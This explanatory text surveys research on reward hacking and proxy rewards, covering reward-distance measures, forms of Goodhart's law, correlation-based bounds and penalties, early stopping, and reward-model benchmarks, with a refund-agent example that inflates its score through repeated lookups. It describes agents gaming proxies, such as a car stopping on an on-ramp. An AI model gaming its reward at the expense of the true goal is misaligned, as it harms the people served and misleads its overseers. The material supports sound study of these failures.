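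Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, developed a family of distances, called Standardised Reward Comparison, that removes one more difference. Suppose one reward always gives 1 point for an action, while another gives 2 points or 0 depending on which of two equally likely states follows. The average is the same, so the difference has no effect on which policies are better. One version of STARC replaces each reward with

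E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where the average is over the states S′ that can follow the action, and V(s) is the expected return from state s under some fixed policy. It then rescales both rewards to the same size and measures how far apart they are.

| Distance | What it removes | What it guarantees about lost performance |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Shaping, constants and scale | An upper limit for the best policies, even if the environment changes |
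| DARD | Shaping, constants and scale, using mostly realistic transitions | No proven limit |
| STARC | Shaping, scale and differences that average out over the next state | Upper and lower limits on the worst-case loss, relative to the range of possible returns |

STARC's upper limit covers any change from one policy to another that the candidate reward rates at least as highly, so it applies even when training doesn't find the best policy. The lower limit guarantees that when the distance is large, some change of this kind would cause a substantial loss. EPIC has no such lower limit. Skalse and colleagues also criticize EPIC's upper limit because it depends on the size of the rewards, which can be large even when all policies have nearly the same return.

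Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random tasks with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for the corresponding version of STARC. The method was less precise in Reacher, a simulated robot arm. The estimated distance between a reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90, although the true distance is zero. The estimated distance to a random reward was 1.38. They attribute the error to noise, which always increases the estimate. The distances still ranked the rewards as expected, but a designer could not have used them to calculate a meaningful limit on regret.

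All three methods also need a reference reward, because a distance between two rewards doesn't show whether either is right. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that a true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and looking for clusters, since a larger cluster is more likely to be correct. This works only if the methods make different mistakes, and reward models trained on the same biased judgments may make the same ones.

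Even a comparison with the true reward can miss an exploit if the sampled transitions don't include it. Gleave and colleagues showed this with a reward called Mirage, for a task in which an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. Mirage was identical to the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it was higher than at the goal. The EPIC distance between the two rewards was only 0.00005 on transitions from an expert policy and 0.017 on transitions from random actions. Yet agents trained on Mirage had an average true return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for agents trained on the true reward.

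A mixture of expert and random behavior gave a distance of 0.397, because the expert got around the wall and random actions then led the agent to the spot. Gleave and colleagues could tell which sample was adequate because they had created the exploit themselves. A designer who doesn't know where an exploit is can only sample as widely as possible.

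## Why a correlation can fail once the proxy is optimised

Faster cars usually reach their destination sooner, so average speed seems a reasonable reward for a program that helps control traffic. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) tested this reward in a simulator where a few self-driving cars share a highway with human drivers. The true goal was a short average commute. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds went with shorter commutes. After training on average speed, a self-driving car stopped on the on-ramp and stayed there. Highway traffic no longer had to slow down for merging cars, so average speed rose, but the cars behind the stopped one never reached their destinations.

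The correlation was real, but it described how people drive, and people hardly ever stop on an on-ramp indefinitely. Every statistic calculated on recorded attempts similarly describes only one distribution of behavior, usually the base policy's. Training then moves the agent to a different distribution, toward behavior that the proxy reward scores too highly.

### A rare exploit under growing pressure

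Suppose the refund agent's attempts come in three kinds.

| Kind of attempt | Share under the base policy | Points | Problem solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary failure | 49.95% | 0 | No |
| Ordinary success | 49.95% | 1 | Yes |
| Repeated lookups | 0.1% | 6 | No |

The correlation between points and success is 0.93. The retailer trains the agent to maximize its average points minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base policy. This divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, averaged over the new policy's behavior. Developers of language models commonly use this penalty to keep a model close to where it started. If the agent can choose freely among the three kinds of attempt, the best policy multiplies the base policy's share of each kind by exp(points/β), then rescales the shares to sum to 1. A smaller β means more optimization pressure.

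| β | Repeated lookups | Successes | Correlation between points and success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.1% | 50% | 0.93 |
| 2 | 1.5% | 61% | 0.46 |
| 1.5 | 3.6% | 64% | 0.18 |
| 1 | 18% | 60% | −0.40 |
| 0.5 | 97% | 2% | −0.91 |

The average points rise in every row of the table, from 0.5 to 5.9. The success rate rises at first because ordinary successes also earn more points than failures. A pilot run that stopped at β = 1.5 would therefore appear to show an improvement. By then the correlation has fallen to 0.18, so measuring it again during training would have revealed the problem before the success rate fell.

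### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being good once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2019) distinguishes four forms of it.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the proxy. Suppose a model scores refund conversations, and each score is the conversation's true quality plus an independent error. If quality and error are both normally distributed with the same spread, conversations that score 2 points above average are only 1 point better on average, because error accounts for the other point. If noise is the only problem, selecting high-scoring conversations still improves quality, but by less than the increase in score.

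In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds over the usual range fails outside it. Rewarding the agent with one point per sentence of explanation may work well while replies have two to six sentences, because more explanation helps customers understand. But training can push the agent to write sixty sentences, which customers won't read.

Causal Goodhart arises when the proxy and the goal go together without the proxy causing the goal. Conversations that go well tend to end politely because there is nothing left to argue about. An agent that earns points for a polite close can simply add one after refusing a valid refund. (In medicine, a treatment can even improve an early marker and worsen the outcome, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.)

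In adversarial Goodhart, someone with other aims learns what the proxy is and exploits it. Suppose the retailer trains the agent on live conversations and gives it a point whenever the customer presses a button marked "solved". Customers can then offer to press the button in exchange for refunds they are not owed.

One exploit can combine several forms of failure. For example, lookups accompany competent work without causing success, and making twenty of them is also far outside the normal range. Identifying the form matters because the repairs differ. A more accurate scoring model reduces noise, but even a perfectly accurate count of polite endings would still reward the wrong thing.

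### Proxies that could never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise its expected return while lowering the true one. A proxy that gives every policy the same return is trivially unhackable. They prove that, over the set of all policies, any other proxy is unhackable only if it ranks the policies in the same order as the true reward. Potential-based shaping preserves this order, so it is safe under any amount of optimisation pressure.

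A policy's expected return is a linear function of how often it takes each action in each state. If the functions for the proxy and the true reward point in even slightly different directions, some change in those frequencies raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. A policy that sometimes takes every action can shift its frequencies slightly in any feasible direction, including that one.

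For example, the driving reward from the previous section ranked the three basic policies correctly but misranked a mixture of safe driving and crashing. Randomizing among the three produces a whole range of policies between them, and the reward and the true goal rank some of these differently.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* also shows that limiting the set to policies that score well on the proxy does not remove the problem. The problem can be avoided with finite sets of policies, for which the paper gives exact conditions. If the retailer is choosing among three finished agents with true values of 1, 2 and 3, a proxy that scores them 1, 2 and 10 still ranks them correctly. Training usually passes through policies that randomize, so the finite case is more useful for choosing among finished agents than for training one.

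The impossibility result counts any disagreement between the proxy and the true reward, even a drop in true return from 0.99 to 0.98 between two policies that training would never reach. It rules out a general guarantee, but whether a particular proxy does harm depends on where training starts and how far it goes.

### Correlation under a base policy

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore judge a proxy relative to a base policy. Let R be the true reward for taking an action in a state and P the proxy reward. The proxy is r-correlated if

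r = E[(P − P̄)(R − R̄)] / (σ_P σ_R) > 0,

where the average E, the means P̄ and R̄, and the standard deviations σ_P and σ_R all refer to the states and actions that the base policy visits, with later steps discounted. This is an ordinary Pearson correlation, but over single steps. The retailer can't insert a correlation between total points and outcomes unless it treats each attempt as one action, as developers often do when a language model gives a single answer to a prompt.

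The definition allows the proxy P and the true reward R to differ by any amount in situations the base policy never reaches. It also covers learned rewards. If a reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's behavior is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, then the correlation r is at least 1 − ε.

In their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. A proxy is hackable if at least one of its optimal policies has a lower true return than the base policy. This comparison excludes cases where training on the proxy merely gives a mediocre result. It also means that whether a result counts as reward hacking depends on the base policy, since a very poor one is easy to improve on.

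The main theorem gives a lower bound on the true improvement. Let ΔR and ΔP be the changes in average true and proxy reward per step, compared with the base policy. Then

ΔR/σ_R ≥ (1/r) · (ΔP/σ_P − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how far the new policy's behavior has moved from the base policy's. Each state-action pair contributes the squared difference between the shares of time the two policies spend on it, divided by the base policy's share, and χ² is the sum of these terms. If one behavior grows from 1% of steps to 21% and everything else shrinks in proportion, χ² is about 4. If it grows to 41%, χ² is about 16. χ² is infinite if the new policy ever does something the base policy never does, so the theorem excludes that case.

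Let p and t be the proxy and true rewards, rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, and let r be their correlation under that policy. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, p − rt, then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to another distribution can shift this mean by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new distribution from the base one. The proxy's gain is r times the true gain plus this shift, and in the worst case the shift reaches its maximum and is all false gain.

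Suppose training raises the average proxy reward by 1.5 standard deviations.

| r | χ² | Largest possible false gain | Lower bound on true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1.73 | −0.46 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 1.74 | −0.27 |

Only the first row shows a guaranteed improvement. To guarantee one at this proxy gain, r must exceed 0.66 when χ² is 4 and 0.93 when χ² is 16. No fixed threshold makes a correlation good enough, because the required level rises as training moves the policy further. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the bound can never exceed √χ² times (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, so dividing by r does not favor weak correlations. The factor multiplying √χ² is 0.63 when r is 0.9 and 0.27 when r is 0.5.

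A negative bound does not prove that training did harm. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task in which some policy improves both the proxy and the true reward, but the bound is never above zero. The bound is calculated for the worst true reward consistent with r, and the policy may do much better on the actual one. In the example with repeated lookups, the bound happens to be almost exact. If each attempt counts as one action, the bound at β = 1.5 is 0.26 standard deviations and the true gain is 0.28. At β = 0.5, the bound is −0.96 and the true change is −0.95.

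### Five tasks in which the correlation broke down

Laidlaw and colleagues tested their definition on the traffic task and four others. In a pandemic simulator, the policy sets the level of lockdown and the proxy leaves out the political downsides. In a type 1 diabetes simulator, the policy doses insulin and the proxy emphasizes the price of insulin over the patient's health. In a language model task, the proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward. In a toy grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but also earns proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, which makes all the tomatoes look watered to the robot.

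In all five tasks, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. The last column shows results from training with a χ² penalty, using the best of several penalty strengths.

| Task | Base policy | Trained on the proxy, no penalty | Trained on the proxy with a χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
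| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, training made the true reward worse in every task, and about 25 times worse in the traffic task. The table does not show how often this happens in practice, because most of the tasks were known examples of reward hacking and the researchers tuned the training settings so that hacking would occur without a penalty.

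The penalty follows from the theorem. The agent maximizes its average proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_P√(1 − r²), so a weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty for departing from the base policy. The results in the last column are encouraging because the same flawed proxies produced real improvements. However, the researchers chose the penalty's strength using the true reward, which designers can't do if they have no measure of the true goal. In traffic, a penalty at a quarter of the best strength gave a true reward of −54.35 thousand, nearly as bad as no penalty.

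The language-model result is also more modest than the table suggests. When GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, compared answers from before and after training, it preferred the trained model's 52.8% of the time with the χ² penalty and 51.5% with the usual KL penalty. The stronger argument for χ² in this experiment is its consistency across runs. The worst of the five runs won 52.0% of comparisons with χ², but only 11.9% with KL.

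The penalty's effect also depends on what it compares. The usual penalty compares the two policies' action probabilities in each state. By that measure, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at every step stays close to the base policy, yet the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. In the glucose task, policies trained with penalties on action probabilities never improved on the base policy, whereas policies trained with penalties on the states and actions visited did. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a language model that writes one answer, but they differ for an agent like the refund agent, whose customers and databases respond to what it does.

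### Where the value of r comes from

The bound and the penalty both depend on r, which designers have to estimate. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, suggest measuring the true reward on a sample of the base policy's steps and using Fisher's z-transformation to calculate a confidence interval for r. Suppose the retailer has experts grade 100 steps and finds a correlation of 0.7. The 95% interval runs from 0.58 to 0.79. With a proxy gain of 1.5 and a χ² of 4, the bound is 0.10 at the estimated correlation but negative at the lower end of the interval. With 1,000 graded steps, the lower end would be 0.67, which is barely high enough to make the bound positive.

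Even this interval can be too optimistic. It treats the steps as independent, although steps from the same attempt rarely are, and it can't account for behavior missing from the sample. In the refund example, 100 recorded attempts have a 90% chance of containing no repeated lookups. In such a sample, the points match success perfectly, so the estimate of r is 1 and the recommended penalty is zero, which puts no limit on how much the agent uses the exploit.

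Liu and colleagues also propose a different way to train. They consider every true reward that has correlation r with the proxy and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. For any given policy, they can calculate that worst case exactly. If g is the proxy gain in standard deviations, the true gain is at least

rg − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²).

For an r of 0.9, a gain of 1.5 and a χ² of 4, this raises the guarantee from 0.70 to 0.77. The guarantees in the other two rows of the earlier table stay negative, at −0.40 and −0.27.

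The method was tested on the same five tasks, with r chosen by searching for the value that gave the best worst-case result. The final policies beat the base policy on true reward in every task. They did better than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues in two tasks and worse in three, although that method had the advantage of a penalty chosen using the true reward. In the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato tasks, the worst-case return was still below the base policy's, so the theory did not guarantee the improvements seen there.

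The wrong r can still make the agent worse than the base policy. In the traffic task, the base policy scored −1,004. Training with an r of 0.3 or 0.4 raised this to about −750 and −733, but an r of 0.2 lowered it to −1,313 and an r of 0.9 to −1,337. Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a moderate value, around 0.3 to 0.4, when designers know nothing about r. That advice fits the traffic and tomato tasks, but an r of 0.4 did worse than the base policy in the pandemic task (−19.2 against −12.0) and the glucose task (−113.5 thousand against −79.7 thousand). They acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose r.

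One difficulty is measuring how far the learned policy's behavior has moved from the base policy's. Both methods train a second network to tell the two policies' behavior apart and calculate χ² from its outputs. Liu and colleagues found that the original version trained this network too little, so some policies still visited states that the base policy never reached. More training helped in several tasks, but they suspect that the network still misses rare events.

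### Stopping before the true reward falls

A penalty keeps the agent near the base policy throughout training. Designers can also train normally and stop early, provided they know when to stop. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues studied how the true reward changes as optimisation pressure on a proxy increases. They generated small artificial tasks, such as grid worlds and random networks of states, and drew two random rewards for each. They used one as the true reward and mixtures of the two as proxies of varying quality. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward at full pressure was below its earlier peak.

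That percentage depends on the tasks and rewards they sampled, and it includes drops of any size. Their explanation is more broadly useful. The possible frequencies with which policies take each action in each state form a many-sided solid, and training moves through it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. In the interior, this also raises the true reward as long as the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. Eventually some frequency reaches zero and can't fall further, so the path hits a face of the solid and has to turn along it. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. The same can happen at each further face the path hits.

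The refund agent might first learn to look up the right order and issue the right refund, which earns points and satisfies customers. Once it does both nearly every time, it has to raise its score further in other ways, such as by making extra lookups.

Karwowski's group derived a stopping rule from this picture. It needs an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training stops when the proxy gain per unit of change in behavior falls below sin θ times its steepest possible rate. If θ is 30 degrees, training stops once the proxy is improving at less than half its steepest possible rate. The rule prevented every drop in true reward in the experiments, but stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind of task. This happens because the rule stops training as soon as any true reward within the angle would begin to fall, even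 if the actual one would have kept rising.

The angle is also harder to measure than r. It compares the two rewards over everything an agent could do, while r covers only what the base policy does, so data from the base policy isn't enough to determine the angle. If the stopping rule uses too small a value for θ, training may run as far past the peak in true reward as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues recommend early stopping mainly when avoiding a fall in true reward is essential, which seems right given how much improvement stopping early can give up.

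*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) contains the best-known curves of this kind for language models. Gao and colleagues treated one reward model as the gold standard, trained others to imitate it, and optimized language models against the imitations. According to Karwowski and colleagues' summary, the gold-standard score rose and then fell, and the effect was weaker with larger reward models and more training data. The models are now several generations old, so the exact curves may not apply to current ones. The experiment also compared the imitations with another model rather than with people's judgments. Laidlaw and colleagues borrowed this design but did not train on their own stand-in for the true reward, because enough optimization could exploit it too.

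### Rare large errors and small average errors

Whether a KL penalty is enough depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. The distribution of errors is heavy-tailed if errors become rarer only slowly as their size increases. Suppose the base policy produces an answer with a proxy score of 10,000 once in 100 million answers, and all other answers score about zero. A policy that produces such an answer 1% of the time raises the average score by 100, with a KL divergence of only 0.13. Now suppose that a score of 1,000,000 occurs once in a trillion answers. Producing it 0.1% of the time raises the average by 1,000, with a KL divergence of 0.02. The gain is ten times as large and the penalty is smaller. In both cases, at least 99% of the answers are the same as before, and if the high scores are errors, the true reward does not improve.

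*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy while being no more useful than it. When the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, a KL penalty works as intended. The paper's measurements of existing reward models were consistent with light tails, so the heavy-tailed result is more relevant to future rewards than to current ones.

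The χ² divergence is much more sensitive to rare behavior. In the two examples it is about 10,000 and 1,000,000, and the square roots of these values, 100 and 1,000, match the gains in score. This supports Laidlaw and colleagues' preference for χ², although their theorem assumes that the proxy has a finite standard deviation, which proxies with the heaviest tails don't have. For a shaped reward, designers can cap the total points per attempt. If the total can vary by at most 10 points, a KL divergence of 0.02 can't raise the average by more than 1 point.

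A small average error is not a sufficient safeguard either. In the refund example, the points are wrong only for repeated lookups, which occur in one attempt out of 1,000 and earn 6 points instead of 0. The average error is therefore only 0.006 points, but a policy that maximizes the points still fails every time. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) proves that a low enough average error guarantees a small loss, but that for any fixed level of error, some data distributions still allow a large one. Penalties for leaving the base policy do not fully remove the problem.

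How low the average error must be depends on the rarest behavior that training could find. Suppose an exploit earns one point too many and occurs once in a million attempts. To rule it out from the average alone, the retailer would have to show that the average error is below one millionth of a point, which no realistic number of recorded attempts could establish.

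## Whether scores before training predict results after it

Predictive validity, a term from psychological testing, is how well a score predicts something measured later, as an entrance exam might predict students' grades. A test of a shaped reward has predictive validity if the rewards that score best on it also produce the best policies. To check this, researchers score several candidate rewards, train a policy on each, evaluate the policies with the true-goal measure and correlate the two sets of results. These studies tend to be small because each candidate requires a training run and provides only one data point.

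Most of the evidence comes from reward models, which developers train to score a language model's answers, usually from human preferences between pairs of answers. Few researchers have tested whether a hand-written shaped reward's score before training predicts the results after it, so designers have to judge which findings carry over.

### Ranking accuracy

The standard test of a reward model is ranking accuracy. Testers collect prompts with one good answer and one or more worse ones, and count how often the reward model gives the good answer the highest score. With two answers per prompt, ranking accuracy is close to the within-task AUROC for recorded attempts.

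In 2024, Frick and colleagues introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, a benchmark that scores reward models on 12 metrics in 12 domains. They correlated the metrics with the performance of language models trained using those reward models. However, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *R-Align* that this training used Direct Preference Optimization, which learns from a fixed set of comparisons. The correlations therefore couldn't show what happens when a policy keeps producing new answers for the reward model to score.

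In 2024, Wen and colleagues examined whether ranking accuracy predicts the results of training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) lists this study among several in which the two were often poorly correlated.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. Most prompts have one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The domains include factual accuracy, mathematics, safety and following precise instructions. Another domain has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, and tests whether a reward model avoids strong preferences among those answers.

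### Choosing answers and training a policy

Malik and colleagues first tested whether their benchmark predicts success in best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. They used 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers to each question, and compared the results on seven sets of tasks with the models' benchmark scores. The Pearson correlation between the two was 0.87.

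The benchmark was much less useful for predicting the results of training. Malik and colleagues trained one starting policy with 17 of the reward models, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Like GRPO, PPO is a policy-gradient method, meaning it adjusts a policy directly to make better-rewarded behavior more likely. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks. Training with a decent reward model raised this to around 60, with little difference between reward models that had scored 50% and 68% on the benchmark. Low benchmark scores were still a rough sign of poor results.

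Some reward models with high scores produced poor policies. The largest drops occurred when the reward model and the policy came from different starting models, even when both starting models were derived from the same base model, Llama 3.1 8B. Results also suffered when the reward model was trained on a different set of prompts than the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but "not sufficient". They recommend copying the recipe for a high-scoring reward model rather than using the model itself.

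They also reported the best checkpoint (saved version of the policy) from each set of runs, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would still be scored at its best. The similar results for decent reward models may therefore hide differences in how long each one remains safe to optimize.

Selection is easier to predict partly because it changes behavior less. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 attempts (best-of-16) can't make any answer more than 16 times as likely as before. In the earlier refund example, 0.1% of attempts are high-scoring failures with repeated lookups. Best-of-16 would select one of these failures 1.6% of the time and a success 98% of the time. Training on the same points under strong optimisation pressure produced repeated lookups 97% of the time. A designer could therefore correctly validate the points for selection and still get a bad agent by training on them.

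### Two judges with the same accuracy

Lai and colleagues found a sharper contrast between RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, two reward models that explain their reasoning before choosing the better of two answers. Their accuracy on three benchmarks was nearly equal, at 74.7%, 88.5% and 65.1% for RRM-32B and 74.1%, 87.9% and 65.2% for Qwen3-14B. The researchers then used each model as the judge in a separate run training the same policy, Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily in both runs. On separate tests of science, coding, instruction following and general conversation, the policy kept improving when Qwen3-14B was the judge, but its average score collapsed when RRM-32B was.

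They attribute the difference to what they call spurious correctness, in which a judge chooses the right answer for the wrong reason. In their example, a judge compares replies to someone upset about a failed presentation. It correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but its reason is that the reply has bullet points. A policy trained by that judge could learn to write more bullet points instead of showing more sympathy. The reason was unsound in 37% to 62% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts, depending on the benchmark, compared with 20% to 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

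Lai and colleagues therefore propose a fidelity score, the share of all comparisons in which the judge's verdict and reason are both right. It correlated far better than accuracy with the average performance of the trained policies. But this result comes from few judges, and one of them, RRM-32B, strongly affects it. The table also gives the correlations without RRM-32B, recalculated from Lai and colleagues' results for six other judges.

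| Benchmark | Accuracy, all judges | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Fidelity, all judges | Fidelity, without RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| PPE-Preference | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Most of the fidelity score's advantage comes from one run that collapsed. This result matters because designers want a test to catch such runs, but one collapse isn't enough to show how reliably the score would catch others. The remaining six judges are all versions of Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, so they vary less than the judges a developer might consider.

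The score also predicted the wrong result at least once. When Lai and colleagues trained the judge Qwen3-14B further to give correct verdicts, its fidelity on HelpSteer3 fell from 44.5% to 40.1%, yet the policy trained with it averaged 59.4, slightly above the 59.1 with the original judge. Another concern is that they used Google's Gemini 3 Pro both to write the reference explanations and to decide whether each judge's explanation matched them, although they did check its decisions against those of human annotators.

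Designers of hand-written rewards can check for the same problem more directly, because they know how many points each term contributed. If a reward scores a successful refund attempt above a failed one only because of the point for a polite closing, it has ranked them correctly for the wrong reason.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Ranking accuracy counts every mistake equally, but mistakes can have very different effects on training. Shang and colleagues analyzed these effects for a policy that chooses one complete answer from a fixed set. Each answer y has a number called a logit, and a higher logit makes the answer more likely. If the answers share no features, the policy gradient changes an answer's logit at the rate

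π(y) × (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) is its reward and V is the policy's average reward. An answer gains quickly only if it is both common and better than average. Shang and colleagues use this to sort reward errors by their effect on the true reward.

| Error | Effect on training | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| A bad answer gets a higher reward than the best one | Harmful, because training can favor the bad answer | Repeated lookups earn more than a correct refund |
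| A bad answer gets a middling reward and is more common than the best one | Harmful, because training can stall there | A polite refusal of a valid refund earns half the points |
| An answer other than the best gets the wrong reward, but still less than the starting average | Usually benign, because training makes the answer less likely anyway | A rude refusal earns 0.1 points instead of 0 |
| A very rare answer gets the wrong reward | Benign for a limited amount of training | The agent almost never uses an exploit that earns extra points |
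| A mediocre answer gets a low reward and is more common than the best one | Can be beneficial, because it steers training away from the mediocre answer | A refund of the wrong amount earns nothing |

The claim about rare answers is consistent with the example in which repeated lookups take over. At the start of that example, the logit for ordinary successes rises about 45 times as fast as the logit for repeated lookups, because ordinary successes are much more common. Once nearly every attempt succeeds, an ordinary success is no better than average, while repeated lookups still earn about 5 points more, so a long enough run can move toward them. The proof allows for this, since it covers only errors whose probability is below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time.

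### How mediocre answers attract probability

In one simulation, Shang and colleagues gave a policy five possible answers. The best has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 5%. A mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%. The other three each have a reward of −1 and share the remaining 45%. The average reward is 0, so the best answer's logit initially rises at a rate of 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, and the mediocre answer's at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

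The mediocre answer gains eight times as fast and soon takes most of the probability. The average reward is then close to 0.8, so the mediocre answer has almost no advantage left. The best answer is still better than average, but it is so rare that its logit hardly moves, and training stalls even though the reward is exactly right.

Suppose the designer instead gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1. This is an error, but the starting average is now −0.9 and only the best answer is above it, so the best answer's logit rises at 0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 and every other logit falls. In the simulation, the policy moved directly to the best answer.

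Shang and colleagues prove that the delay from using the correct reward can be arbitrarily long. If p is the starting probability of the best answer, reaching that answer takes time at least proportional to p^(−14/13) with the correct reward, and at most proportional to 1/p when the mediocre answer gets a low reward. But the ratio of these bounds grows slowly as p shrinks. Ignoring constants, it is only about 3 when p is one in a million. The proof shows that training can stall, but gives little indication of how much time is usually lost.

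Similarity between answers can reverse this result. When a mediocre answer shares features with the best one, making the mediocre answer more likely can also make the best one more likely. If the two are similar enough, rewarding the mediocre answer may even be necessary for the policy to reach the best one. When their features conflict, the mediocre answer delays the policy longer and can prevent it from ever reaching the best answer.

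### Rewards that barely distinguish between answers

A reward can also rank every answer correctly and still lead to slow training. In 2025, Razin and colleagues showed that policy-gradient training slows down when the reward varies little among the answers a policy produces. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct. One reward gives 0.51 for a correct answer and 0.50 for a wrong one, and another gives 0.9 and 0.1. Both rank the answers perfectly, but each score is 0.005 from the average under the first reward and 0.4 from it under the second. Without rescaling, the first reward produces updates 80 times smaller.

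GRPO would remove this difference by dividing by the standard deviation. But if the reward also has random errors of about 0.01, the division would magnify those too, so the low variance could make training noisy instead of slow.

The variance in reward across attempts depends on the policy as well as the reward function. Points for looking up an order can provide a training signal for an agent that does so half the time, but not for one that always does, because all its attempts earn the same points.

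High variance at the start does not guarantee fast learning. In the simulation by Shang and colleagues, the starting variance is 0.82 with the correct reward and 0.19 with the altered one, yet learning stalls with the correct reward. Its variance collapses later, when nearly all the probability is on the mediocre answer. Designers should therefore keep measuring variance during training, particularly if progress stops.

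### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues used their categories to adjust ranking accuracy. Harm-aware accuracy counts a comparison as correct if

highest score of a worse answer < max(score of the preferred answer, V̄),

where V̄ is the average reward of answers that the starting policy writes to the same prompt, estimated from ten samples. Suppose the average is 0.6, the preferred answer scores 0.3 and a worse one scores 0.4. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake. Harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because training should make the worse answer less likely anyway. The adjustment can be too forgiving, since it also excuses a reward model that scores an excellent answer below average.

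They tested the measure by training four small language models with each of 13 reward models. A separate reward model stood in for the true goal. The table gives Spearman correlations, calculated from their published results, between each measure and the increase in true reward. It also gives the share of the best possible increase that a developer would lose by choosing the reward model that scores highest on each measure.

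| Starting policy | Correlation, ordinary | Correlation, harm-aware | Loss, ordinary | Loss, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.13 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.12 | 0.40 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

The harm-aware measure helped for the two Llama models and made almost no difference to the correlations for the others. With only 13 reward models, a correlation must reach about 0.56 to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level, and none of these correlations does. Both 0% losses also depend on one reward model, which happened to have the highest harm-aware accuracy and produce the best policy in both cases.

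For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the two measures are almost identical. This is probably because the model was not trained to follow instructions, so its own answers score poorly and the worse answers in the test rarely score below the model's average.

Shang and colleagues also gave more weight to comparisons between likely answers, but this didn't consistently help. The choice of prompts mattered more. Accuracy correlated negatively with true improvement when they calculated it on prompts from RewardBench 2 instead of the training prompts. They acknowledge that robust evaluation of reward models is still an open problem, and suggest that rankings may contain too little information about the true reward to solve it.

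### When partial credit stalls learning

The attraction to mediocre answers suggests that partial credit could backfire. To test this, Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions at once, one of which might be to start the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each instruction the model followed, while the other gave 1 point only if it followed both.

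When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. When the model started out about equally good at the two, both rewards tended to work. The patterns were similar with a Llama model and an OLMo model.

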